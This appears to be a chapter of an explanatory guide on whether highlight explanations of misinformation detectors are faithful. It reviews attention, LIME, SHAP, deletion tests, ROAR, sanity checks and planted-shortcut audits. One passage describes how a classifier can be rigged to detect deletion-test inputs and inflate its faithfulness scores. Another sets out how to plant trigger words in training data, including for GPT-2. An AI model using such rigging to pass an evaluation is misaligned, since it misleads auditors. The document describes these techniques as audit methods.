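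Attention weights can highlight the wrong word, although they seem more direct than these estimates because the network calculates them while reaching its verdict. Many networks mix information between words before the attention layer averages them. In a text that begins "Reuters said", the list of numbers representing "said" may also record that "Reuters" came before it. If the attention layer then gives "said" a large weight, the interface will colour "said", although the useful information came from "Reuters".

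Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention in networks that process a text in both directions and so mix information from the surrounding words into the representation of each word. They ranked the words in each text by attention weight, then compared this ranking with one based on gradients and another based on deleting each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

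The average agreement between attention and gradients was 0.35 for one class and 0.42 for the other on a task that separated business news from world news. It was only 0.08 and 0.13 on posts about baseball and hockey. In a simpler network that did not mix the words first, agreement on the same two tasks was between 0.65 and 0.77, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that the mixing lowered the agreement.

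Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the network gave the same score both times. They concluded that presenting "waste" as the word responsible would be misleading. The main exception was a task of finding diabetes in hospital records, where a few words strongly indicated the disease and changing the weights did affect the output for positive cases.

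Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations Jain and Wallace had found, but not the conclusion they drew from altering the attention weights. A network learns to calculate its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had disconnected the part of the network that calculates attention weights and found new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

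Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks in which every word had the same weight, to see whether attention mattered at all. On the business and world news, these networks had an F1 score of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for networks with ordinary attention. Altering the weights on such a task proves little, because the network doesn't need them, and Wiegreffe and Pinter left both the news and the sports posts out of their later experiments. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, the attention weights already varied a lot between these networks, which made the weights Jain and Wallace had found there less remarkable.

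Next, they trained one network to imitate another's outputs while using very different attention weights. The imitation worked, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. On film reviews, the imitator's F1 was 0.905, close to the original's 0.902. Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the imitator's weights were as informative as the original's by giving each set to a simple network that processed each word without its context.

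| Weights given to the simple network | F1 on film reviews |
|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.905 |
| From the imitator | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful for the task, and the imitator's did not. The results were similar on two of the other three datasets, but the imitator's weights worked as well as the originals on hospital records about anaemia.

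Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights can indicate which words are useful for a task. But they also confirmed that networks can reach nearly the same outputs with very different weights, and they warned against treating attention as the only true explanation of a decision. The same caution applies to the comments that dEFEND ranked by attention.

Both studies used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models. Attention has a more obvious limitation in transformer classifiers, where *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports that raw attention weights ranked the words almost identically whichever class they were supposed to explain. In a misinformation detector, highlighting based on these weights would mark much the same words as reasons for "fake" and for "real". Several methods that combined attention with gradients did not have this problem.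 *Order in the Court* (2021) cites other researchers who asked a more basic question, which is why anyone should try to make attention faithful when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

### Explanations based on broken text

LIME and SHAP, two of those methods, run the detector on altered copies of the text. From the headline "Officials deny that vaccine causes infertility", LIME might produce "Officials vaccine causes infertility" or "that causes". The detector's training data probably contained no fragments like these. If the "fake" score rises when "deny" is missing, the detector may have learned that careful reports use this word, but the broken grammar may also have raised the score.

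Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to testing a model on text whose words have been replaced. People expect a highlight to show what the model learned from its data. The data contained no such altered text, so the model's response to it can depend heavily on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training. Earlier critics had made a different objection, that nobody could tell whether the score changed because information was missing or because the text looked strange. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a particular trained model, replacing the words certainly caused the change.

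They illustrate this with a model that classifies single words and a method that replaces each word with a mask, a symbol meaning "word hidden". The same problem could affect a misinformation detector trained on single words. Suppose two copies of it, trained from different random starting points, both give "hoax" a "fake" probability of 0.9. The mask never appeared in their training data. If one copy happens to give the mask 0.2, the attribution for "hoax" is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the other gives it 0.8, the attribution is only 0.1. Both copies score "hoax" the same, but a user would see a strong highlight from one and hardly any from the other.

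Hase and colleagues' solution is to include broken text in the training data. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. The models then handled such fragments much more consistently, and their accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, including FEVER. The method cannot remove the influence of chance entirely. It also requires retraining, so it doesn't help explain a detector that is already in use.

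Integrated gradients has a similar weakness. Siwek and colleagues calculated gradients at several dozen points between an empty text and the real article, and most of these points are blends of numbers that don't correspond to any words. An ordinary gradient avoids such blends because it uses only the real text. However, it describes the effect of changes in the numbers that are smaller than any edit to an article could produce.

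The explanation also depends on the number of altered copies. To save time, Siwek and colleagues allowed SHAP only 100 copies of each article, too few to remove each word of a long article individually. They used about 1,000 for LIME. Because LIME chooses its copies at random, repeated runs on the same text can give different results. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes this problem as well documented. Siwek and colleagues fixed the random numbers so that others could repeat their results, but this does not make their sample more representative.

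These errors are accidental, but people can also manipulate post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the verdict, to misrepresent a model.

### Different methods, different words

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

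Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of top-ranked words that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the words that are also in the same position in both lists. Suppose one method's top four words are "Reuters", "said", "shocking" and "cure", in that order, and another's are "said", "Reuters", "shocking" and "Tuesday". The lists share three of their four words, so feature agreement is 0.75. Only "shocking" is in the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.25.

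The researchers applied six explanation methods to a network that sorted news sentences by topic, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1. This measure is strict, because one extra word at the top of a list moves all the others down and can reduce agreement to zero. But the methods also differed on less strict measures. Even two closely related gradient methods shared only 61% of their top words. When the researchers compared the rankings of all the words, the correlation between SHAP and the other methods was between 0.2 and 0.4, where 1 means identical rankings.

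LIME and SHAP agreed much better on photographs. The researchers had divided the photographs into large regions, and the two methods shared 95% of their top regions. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of pieces a method ranks. If so, a long news article would be an especially hard case.

Newer studies of fake-news detectors offer less direct evidence. *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability* (2025) reports that SHAP emphasised "hoax" while LIME emphasised "microchip". But the SHAP result summarised a whole dataset and the LIME result concerned individual items, so both could be correct. Siwek and colleagues scored the methods by removing and keeping the highlighted words. SHAP did best on the network that processed articles word by word, and integrated gradients did best on the one that looked for short phrases. They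 considered the differences moderate but did not report how many highlighted words the methods shared. Outside text, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors in a credit-risk model, yet LIME's top factor ranked eleventh for SHAP.

Part of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods. Kamp and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 symbols or words with random labels, a task that no model could learn. They then applied six attribution methods. No position should have been more important than another, but the methods systematically gave higher scores to some positions. For example, a simple gradient method often marked the first symbol as important when applied to ModernBERT. News agencies usually put their name at the start of a report, so a method with this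 bias might highlight "Reuters" even if the detector had not relied on it.

In all six of Kamp and colleagues' comparisons, the method that differed most from the others also most strongly favored words in certain positions. An explanation that disagrees with all the others therefore deserves some suspicion. Agreement is weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because similar methods can make the same mistake.

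People have little to guide them when explanations conflict. Krishna and colleagues showed about two dozen researchers and industry practitioners pairs of explanations for a model that predicts reoffending, and also asked how they dealt with disagreements between explanations in their own work. In 86% of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

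Highlights from two detectors may differ legitimately, because the detectors rely on different words. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that different kinds of model can make the same predictions and still receive different attributions, and gives a mathematical argument that more data would not remove the difference. For instance, one misinformation detector might rely on "Reuters" and another on the days of the week. Even if they gave the same verdict on an article, faithful highlights would differ.

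### The reason a reader supplies

Even a faithful highlight shows only which words affected the detector's decision, and the reader has to work out why. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish the chain of causes behind a decision (causal attribution) from the beliefs and goals that people read into it (social attribution). People who say that a woman drank water because she was thirsty are describing her reasons as well as her behaviour, and they do much the same with software. If a translation system always treats "doctor" as masculine, users may infer that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit system of beliefs.

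Suppose a detector labels the post "Pfizer knew about the side effects" as fake and highlights "Pfizer". The cause could be that many of the false posts in the training data mentioned Pfizer. But the highlight is also compatible with other explanations, so one reader might assume that the detector compared the claim with the company's records, and another might suspect that its developers wanted to protect drug companies.

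People who misunderstand why a word was highlighted can respond in the wrong way. Jacovi and Goldberg list three uses for highlights: disputing a decision, finding faults in a model, and deciding whether to take its advice. An author disputing the Pfizer verdict might send the company's trial data, which would make no difference to a detector that reacts only to the name. A reader looking for advice might trust the verdict more because "Pfizer" seems like a sensible word for the detector to use.

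Such misunderstandings can still occur with the two-component systems from the first section, in which one component selects the words that the other receives. To check whether the positions of the selected words could reveal the label in existing systems, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. On film reviews, it correctly predicted one system's decisions 69% of the time and another's only 54%, where guessing would give 50%. These results show that the positional information was available, but they do not prove that either system used it.

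The selected words can also look like good evidence when the decision came from something else. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical review that praises a film about the history of Iran but says its short length disappointed the reviewer. The first component could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then select "disappointed" because the second component will respond to that word. In a misinformation detector, the first component might recognise an unreliable website by its name and select the sentence "Doctors are hiding the truth". The author would then defend that sentence, unaware that the website's name had determined the verdict.

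## How do deletion tests check highlighted evidence?

If a highlighted word contributed to a verdict, removing it should usually change the detector's score. A deletion test removes either the highlighted words or everything else, then runs the detector again and measures the change. The test can check a highlight even when no one knows the right explanation beforehand.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) proposed two scores of this kind, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in *ERASER*. ERASER is a benchmark for comparing explanation methods, with seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label, including the supported and refuted claims from FEVER. DeYoung and colleagues offered the scores as a starting point and considered how best to measure faithfulness an open question.

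### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Both scores start from the probability the detector gives its own verdict on the full text. Comprehensiveness is how far this probability falls when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only the highlighted words remain.

comprehensiveness = probability on the full text − probability without the highlights

sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability on the highlights alone

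A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the detector needed the highlighted words. A low sufficiency score is good because it means those words alone were enough to make the detector about as confident as before. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a sufficient highlight gets a low score, so some researchers reverse the sign.

The invented four-word detector from the first section labels the text "real" when all four words are present. The table shows the probability of "real" for two possible highlights.

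| Highlight | Full text | Highlight removed | Highlight alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "said" | 0.818 | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| "Reuters" | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.943 | 0.64 | −0.13 |

Both scores correctly favour "Reuters", the word that decided the verdict. Its sufficiency is negative because the detector is more confident given "Reuters" alone than given the full text, where "shocking" and "cure" push the score towards "fake" more than "said" pushes it towards "real". A negative sufficiency therefore means that the rest of the text counted against the verdict, not that the highlight is wrong.

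Negative comprehensiveness is more worrying, because it means the highlighted word lowered the probability of the verdict it was supposed to explain. If the interface marked "shocking" as a reason for the "real" verdict, removing the word would raise the probability of that verdict to 0.937, and comprehensiveness would be −0.12.

A good result shows only that the detector used the highlighted word, not that the word is a good reason for the verdict.

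The two scores can also disagree. The detector in the previous section gave an article a score of 1 if it contained either "Getty" or "featured image". If an article contains both and the interface highlights only "Getty", deleting that word leaves the score at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, as it would be for an irrelevant word. Keeping only that word also leaves the score at 1, so sufficiency is 0, which indicates that the word is enough for the verdict. Highlighting both cues would raise comprehensiveness to 1. A highlight can therefore have low comprehensiveness even when it is relevant, because another cue can produce the same score.

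### Results on FEVER

Removing one word from a text of several hundred may change very little, and the result depends on how many words the program removes. DeYoung and colleagues therefore removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaged the results. They also averaged sufficiency over these percentages.

They tested three kinds of highlights on a model that combined BERT with a recurrent network and had an F1 of 0.87 on the FEVER claims. They also ranked the words at random for comparison. The last column of the table shows how well each ranking agrees with the evidence that people had marked. This score works much like average precision in Verma's audit, but for words, so it is high when the marked words come first in the ranking.

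| Highlights | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with people (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.235 |
| Gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.232 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.291 |
| Random | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.244 |

Attention was hardly better than chance. LIME scored far higher than the other methods, but the test may favor it because LIME also finds important words by removing words and measuring how the model's score changes. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness but lost to it on sufficiency, so a developer's choice between the two would depend on which measure they used. Sun argues more generally that no single measure is likely to be enough for every task and use.

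Attention's score of 0.037 on FEVER would be hard to judge without the random highlights for comparison. On another ERASER dataset, random highlights had a comprehensiveness of 0.081, more than twice as high. The scores depend heavily on the model and the texts, so they are mainly useful for comparing highlights of the same length on the same detector.

### Agreement with human-marked evidence

Researchers often evaluate highlights by comparing them with passages that people have marked as evidence. If an annotator marks a ten-word sentence and the detector highlights six words, four of them in that sentence, precision is 4/6, recall is 4/10, and the word-level F1 score is 0.5. People can be quite consistent in marking such evidence. When two members of DeYoung and colleagues' team marked 24 FEVER documents again, their agreement with the existing markings was 0.854 on a scale where 0 is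 chance and 1 is perfect.

However, this comparison measures plausibility. The annotators marked the words a person would need to judge the claim, without knowing how a model would judge it. A FEVER model that relied on the phrase "did not" in the claim could still get a perfect score for highlighting the right Wikipedia sentence. A deletion test would expose the problem, because removing that sentence would barely change the verdict.

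On film reviews, attention's highlights matched people's better than LIME's did (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). DeYoung and colleagues concluded that attention may give plausible explanations that are not faithful.

Models with similar verdict scores can also differ in how well the words they select match the evidence people marked. DeYoung and colleagues trained a model that selects words and classifies the claim from those words alone, once with human-marked evidence and once without. On FEVER, the F1 score for verdicts was 0.719 when the model was trained with the marked evidence and 0.718 when it was not. The F1 score for agreement with the marked words was 0.234 with that training and 0.000 without it.

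Some researchers still use human markings to measure faithfulness. For the Finnish master's thesis *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, Aziz (2026) asked eight people to rate explanations of hate-speech verdicts. Aziz found almost no correlation between their ratings of faithfulness and a "ground-truth" measure based on words that annotators had marked. This doesn't establish that the participants failed to recognise faithful explanations, because the marked words don't show what the classifier used.

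### When deletion makes the text strange

Deletion tests run the detector on text with words removed, so if its confidence falls, the cause may be the strangeness of the text rather than the missing words. LIME and SHAP face the same objection because they also run the detector on broken text.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this effect for images. Their network correctly identified 76.68% of the pictures in a large collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But a new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the first network had failed largely because it had never seen such pictures. Text might lose more information under the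 same treatment, because neighbouring words don't resemble each other the way neighbouring pixels tend to.

Comparing the results with random deletion partly answers this objection, because deleting random words produces strange text too. If removing the highlighted words lowers the probability much more than removing the same number of random words, strangeness alone is a less likely explanation. It could still explain the difference, since removing nouns and verbs may damage a sentence more than removing "the" and "of". Hase and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, proposed training the detector on fragments so that they would no longer be unfamiliar.

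Strange text also makes the scores easy to manipulate, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) demonstrated in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They trained a second model to recognise whether an input was ordinary text, only the highlighted words, or text with the highlighted words removed. The system passed ordinary text to the original classifier as usual. It set the probability of the original verdict to 0 when the highlighted words were missing, and to 1 when the input contained only those words.

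On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based highlights from 0.18 to 0.89. The classifier's F1 on ordinary reviews stayed at 92.4%, and its verdicts and highlights did not change. Even random highlights reached 0.65 with this method, while the best score without it was 0.38, from LIME.

The invented detector would be just as easy to manipulate. A programmer could add a rule that sets the probability of "real" to 0 whenever a text appears to have had "said" deleted. The comprehensiveness of "said" would rise from 0.15 to 0.82, although the verdict on every normal article would stay the same. A developer is unlikely to build such a rule by accident, but a company that has to publish good deletion scores would have a reason to try. An outside auditor should therefore create the altered texts in a way the company can't predict.

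### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". A program ranks the parts of every training and test example by attribution and replaces the top-ranked parts with an uninformative value. The researchers then train a new model on the altered training examples and test it on the altered test examples, which resemble the data it learned from. If its accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the attribution method has found information that matters. When Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to image classifiers, several popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than random highlights.

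ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the one whose decisions needed explaining, a drawback that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The new model can learn to use cues that the old one ignored. In Verma's audit of ISOT, which came close to such a test, the classifier did almost as well after retraining without the name "Reuters". ROAR would therefore indicate that "Reuters" matters little, although a detector trained with the name might depend on it heavily.

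Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and tried to solve the problem of spare cues. Their version, Recursive ROAR, recalculates the highlights after each round of retraining. On ISOT, the first round might hide "Reuters". The retrained detector would then rely on other words, such as "said" and the days of the week, and a faithful method would highlight those so that the next round could hide them. In most of their experiments, they hid another 10% of the words in each round and compared the results with hiding random words.

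They summarised each comparison as a percentage, where 0% means the highlights were no better than random ones. The results varied greatly with the model. On a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored −13.9% for a recurrent network and 56.7% for RoBERTa. Attention was among the better methods for the recurrent network on most tasks, a more favourable result than many earlier studies had found. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one detector will work on another.

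Hiding words can also reveal the label. Suppose a method highlights "hoax" in fake articles but not in real ones. Once the program hides the highlighted words, any article that still contains "hoax" must be real, and the retrained detector can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more faithful.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, raise a deeper problem. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the altered data, and an explanation method can remove that information without reflecting the model at all. Their proof uses an example with two features, which can be adapted to words. Suppose "Reuters" determines the label in a collection and "Tuesday" is useless. One detector uses "Reuters" and another, badly trained, uses "Tuesday". A faithful method would highlight "Tuesday"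 for the second detector, but removing that word and retraining would not lower the accuracy. A program that always highlighted "Reuters", without examining either detector, would score better.

Song and colleagues found signs of this problem in experiments with images. They blurred maps of important pixels in the same way for every model, so the blurring could not add information about the model. One kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 76. This may be partly because deleting the pixels highlighted by a blurred map removes whole patches of the picture. On photographs of birds, accuracy was 71.0% after removing half of the pixels at random points, but 28.2% after removing a single random rectangle of the same size. Removing whole sentences may similarly do more damage than removing scattered words, which would make it unfair to compare a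 method that highlights sentences with one that highlights single words.

Because of these problems, ROAR is better for choosing an explanation method for a type of detector than for checking one detector's highlights. It also requires training many models, which is impractical when the models are very large.

### Randomising the detector

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suggested checking whether a method's highlights depend on the model at all. Their model-randomisation check replaces a network's learned parameters with random numbers, either all at once or one layer at a time from the output backwards. This erases what the network learned in training, so highlights that explain its decisions should change. If they stay the same, they cannot have depended on what the network learned.

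A method that highlights every capitalised word in a news article would mark "Reuters" and many names of people and places, which readers of ISOT articles might find convincing. It would mark the same words after randomisation.

Adebayo and colleagues found real methods that behaved in much this way on images. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values at certain steps, produced nearly the same picture whether or not the network had learned anything. Its output resembled that of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and contains no trained model. Ordinary gradients changed as they should. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions changed completely. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and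 text classification* (2021) later found the same kind of change in integrated gradients for an image network after randomising only the last layer.

A related check shuffles the labels instead. The researchers trained networks on randomly relabelled images until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their highlights with those of a normally trained network. For a misinformation detector, this would mean labelling the training articles "real" or "fake" at random. If the detector trained on those labels produced the same highlights as the original, the highlights could not be explaining what the original had learned about the difference between real and fake articles.

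*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that sanity-check results depend on the data. In new tasks where each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, both ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation passed. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore still pass on another.

Passing this check proves even less, because a program that highlights different random words each time would pass easily. Its highlights would change when the network did. The check can reject a method that ignores the detector, but a method that passes still needs a deletion test.

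### Tests on fake-news detectors

Siwek and colleagues applied deletion tests to the two ISOT detectors from the previous section, one that processes an article word by word and another that looks for short phrases. The last column of the table shows the average fall in the probability as they removed the top-ranked words one by one.

| Detector | Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Average fall |
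|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | SHAP | 0.086 | 0.491 | 0.473 |
| Word by word | LIME | 0.007 | 0.508 | 0.440 |
| Word by word | Integrated gradients | 0.014 | 0.503 | 0.441 |
| Short phrases | SHAP | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.528 |
| Short phrases | LIME | 0.173 | 0.226 | 0.616 |
| Short phrases | Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.201 | 0.650 |

SHAP was best on all three scores for one detector and worst on all three for the other. Like Madsen and colleagues' results, this suggests that a team has to test methods on its own detector. The sample may have been as small as 60 articles, since the average numbers of words needed to change a verdict are all multiples of one-sixtieth.

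The scores for the word-by-word detector are also hard to reconcile. Its comprehensiveness is close to zero, although its probability fell by 0.44 or more on average as words were removed. Siwek and colleagues may have calculated the two columns differently. Their published formula for comprehensiveness uses the probability of "real" for every article, whatever the verdict, so the scores for successful highlights can cancel out. For example, removing the highlights might lower the probability of "real" from 0.95 to 0.35 for a real article and raise it from 0.05 to 0.65 for a fake one. The highlights worked equally well, but the scores are 0.60 and −0.60, which average to zero. DeYoung and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it uses the probability of the detector's own verdict.

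Siwek and colleagues ranked words by the size of each attribution and ignored its sign, which may have lowered the scores further because words that worked against the verdict could rank near the top. For the invented detector, "shocking" would rank second after "Reuters". The attributions are perfectly accurate, but removing those two words gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.39, while removing "Reuters" and "said", the two words that support the verdict, gives 0.73.

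Siwek and colleagues removed each word by replacing it with the symbol that normally fills unused space in short articles. They warn that this creates unnatural input and may distort the word-by-word detector in particular, because it carries information forward from each position to the next. They therefore treat the scores as relative comparisons rather than absolute measures of quality. They also advise against comparing the two detectors' scores, because the scores depend on each detector's properties.

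Lourenço, Paes and Weyde (2026), in *Exploring Content and Social Connections of Fake News*, used deletion to test whether explanations help users judge which verdicts to trust. Their detector labels tweets in English, Spanish and Portuguese, using the text, the numbers of replies, quotes and retweets, and the connections between tweets. It had an F1 of 0.974 on the MuMiN collection. The researchers randomly declared 30% of its input features untrustworthy, removed them, and counted a verdict as one to distrust if it changed. They then simulated a user who estimated from the explanation alone whether the verdict would change. The simulated user recognised trustworthy verdicts with an F1 between 0.80 and 0.82 in nearly all versions of the test.

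This score may be less impressive than it looks. If two-thirds of the verdicts had survived the removal, a simulated user who trusted every verdict would have scored 0.80 without an explanation. Also, many of the features are single numbers from inside a language model, and no real user would recognise these as untrustworthy.

Lourenço and colleagues also added meaningless random features, retrained the detector and counted how often the explanations included them. When they added only a few, explanations of the text-based detector usually included none. But an explanation that includes a meaningless feature can still be correct, because the detector may have learned to rely on a coincidence in the training data. A deletion test on that feature could show whether the detector relies on it.

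Neither study tested a detector built on a current language model, and most of the features in Lourenço and colleagues' study are not words. Both studies are therefore more useful as examples of how to run the tests than as evidence about which method to choose.

### How to test a detector's highlights

A team can run the following checks on its own detector without retraining it.

1. Collect a few hundred items that the detector did not see in training. Include both kinds of verdict and some of the detector's mistakes, because highlights may behave differently when the verdict is wrong.
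2. Produce the highlights exactly as users will see them, with the same number of words. Select words that support the verdict, rather than those with the largest attributions in either direction.
3. Calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency from the probability of the detector's own verdict, and count how many verdicts change. Report the "real" and "fake" verdicts separately.
4. Repeat the test with the same number of random words, at least ten times for each item. Try a simple rule too, such as highlighting the opening words. If comprehensiveness is 0.30 for the highlights and 0.28 for random words, users would learn almost nothing from the highlights.
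5. Remove the words in more than one way, for example by deleting them, masking them and replacing them with words from another article. A result that holds for only one of these may come from the strangeness of the altered text.
6. When comprehensiveness is low but sufficiency is good, look for spare cues. Remove related words together, such as all the photo credits and captions left over from a web page.
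7. Replace the detector's learned parameters with random numbers and produce the highlights again. If they hardly change, try another explanation method.
8. Read the items with the worst scores. An average can hide a group of articles, perhaps from a single publisher, on which the highlights are consistently wrong.

Some detectors return a verdict but no probability. If such a detector's answers vary from run to run, as a language model's often do, the team can run each version of a text many times and use the share of runs that give the original verdict in place of a probability. The team can't randomise the parameters of a model it reaches only through another company's service, so it would have to skip that check.

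When a detector cites a source, the team should remove the whole cited passage, then replace it with one that contradicts the claim. If the verdict stays the same both times, the detector probably did not depend on the cited passage, and the interface should not present it as the reason for the verdict.

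## Would an explanation reveal a shortcut nobody suspected?

A deletion test checks only the words that a method has highlighted. If those words don't matter, the test doesn't identify the ones that do, so a developer who never suspected "Reuters" still won't know that the detector relies on it. To find out whether a method would have pointed to the real cause of a detector's predictions, researchers need a detector for which they already know that cause. The invented four-word detector meets this condition but is too simple to stand in for a neural network, so researchers train real networks on data to which they have added a shortcut.

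### How to plant a shortcut

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) sets out a procedure for text classifiers. Suppose a team wants to apply it to a misinformation detector. The team has 10,000 labelled articles and invents two words that appear in none of them, "zorvex" and "plimtar".

1. The team copies 2,000 of the articles and inserts one of the invented words at a random place in each copy. Every copy with "zorvex" gets the label "fake" and every copy with "plimtar" gets the label "real", whatever the article says.
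2. It trains one detector on all 12,000 articles and another on the original 10,000.
3. It tests both detectors on new articles, each with one of the invented words inserted and a label that depends only on that word.
4. It produces highlights for the first detector's verdicts and checks whether the invented word comes top.

The third step confirms that the detector uses the shortcut. The labels in that test have nothing to do with the articles' content, so a detector can succeed only by using the invented words. The second detector never learned which label those words indicate, so it should be right about half the time. If it did better, something else in the articles would be indicating the label. In Bastings and colleagues' experiments, the models with a planted shortcut scored at least 99.7% on this test and the others scored 50%. Planting the shortcut lowered average accuracy on ordinary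 texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

With a planted shortcut, the team knows the correct highlight before it runs any explanation method. A method passes if it marks "zorvex" and fails if it marks "hoax". A deletion test has no known answer to check against. When either "Getty" or "featured image" was enough for a verdict, deleting "Getty" changed nothing, so a correct highlight looked wrong. Scoring in the planted test also doesn't depend on how the detector reacts to text with words missing.

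However, the invented words are unusually clean cues because they predict the label perfectly and appear nowhere else. A method that misses them will probably miss subtler cues such as "said", but finding them doesn't guarantee that it will find those too.

### Which methods found the planted words

Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an older recurrent network on film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They planted three kinds of shortcut: a single word, a word that counted only if a second word was also present, and a pair of words whose order determined the label. Real shortcuts can also depend on a combination of words. Earlier researchers had found that BERT largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", in which the 3 means nothing without the other words.

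The table shows the results on long film reviews. Each figure is the share of planted words that ranked at the top, meaning first place for a one-word shortcut and the first two places for the others.

| Method | Recurrent: one word | Recurrent: word in context | Recurrent: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
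| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Every method found the single word in the recurrent network, but none found both words of a pair reliably. The plain gradient was clearly the best choice for BERT, although some researchers had considered it unsuitable because it doesn't show which label a word supports. "Gradient × input", which multiplies the gradient by the numbers that represent the word, did well on the recurrent network's ordered pairs but consistently poorly on BERT.

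Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. A gradient gives each word a list of positive and negative numbers, which the software reduces to one attribution. For BERT and the single planted word, using the overall magnitude of the numbers gave the 0.99 in the table. Using their average, which lets positive and negative numbers cancel out, gave 0.41. On the Wikipedia comments, the planted word ranked first with one setting and 48th on average with the other. In the second case, a user who saw twenty highlights would usually have missed the planted word, and nothing on the screen would have indicated a problem.

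The figures come from a single training run of each model, so small differences mean little. The large differences are a good reason for a team to plant shortcuts in its own type of detector, including two-word shortcuts as well as single words.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural cue and a text-generating language model, GPT-2. They altered only 0.3% of the training film reviews, inserting one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative ones. They then swapped names in the test reviews. The model classified 84.1% of positive reviews correctly with the original name, but only 54.3% with the name it had learned to associate with negative reviews. A shortcut can therefore reduce accuracy a lot even if very few training items contain it.

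For 1,000 positive reviews, the researchers compared the attributions of the planted name with those of a random name in the same place. LIME and a new method both separated the two better than integrated gradients did. The new method finds the attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that push the output towards one label, then traces their effect back to individual words. It needed one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Switching off those heads reduced the average damage done by a misleading name from 30 percentage points to 6.

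Eshuijs and colleagues tested only names, using GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. They warn that their method could mislead on other texts. If the model gathers its evidence at the final full stop, the method might mark the full stop as the most important part.

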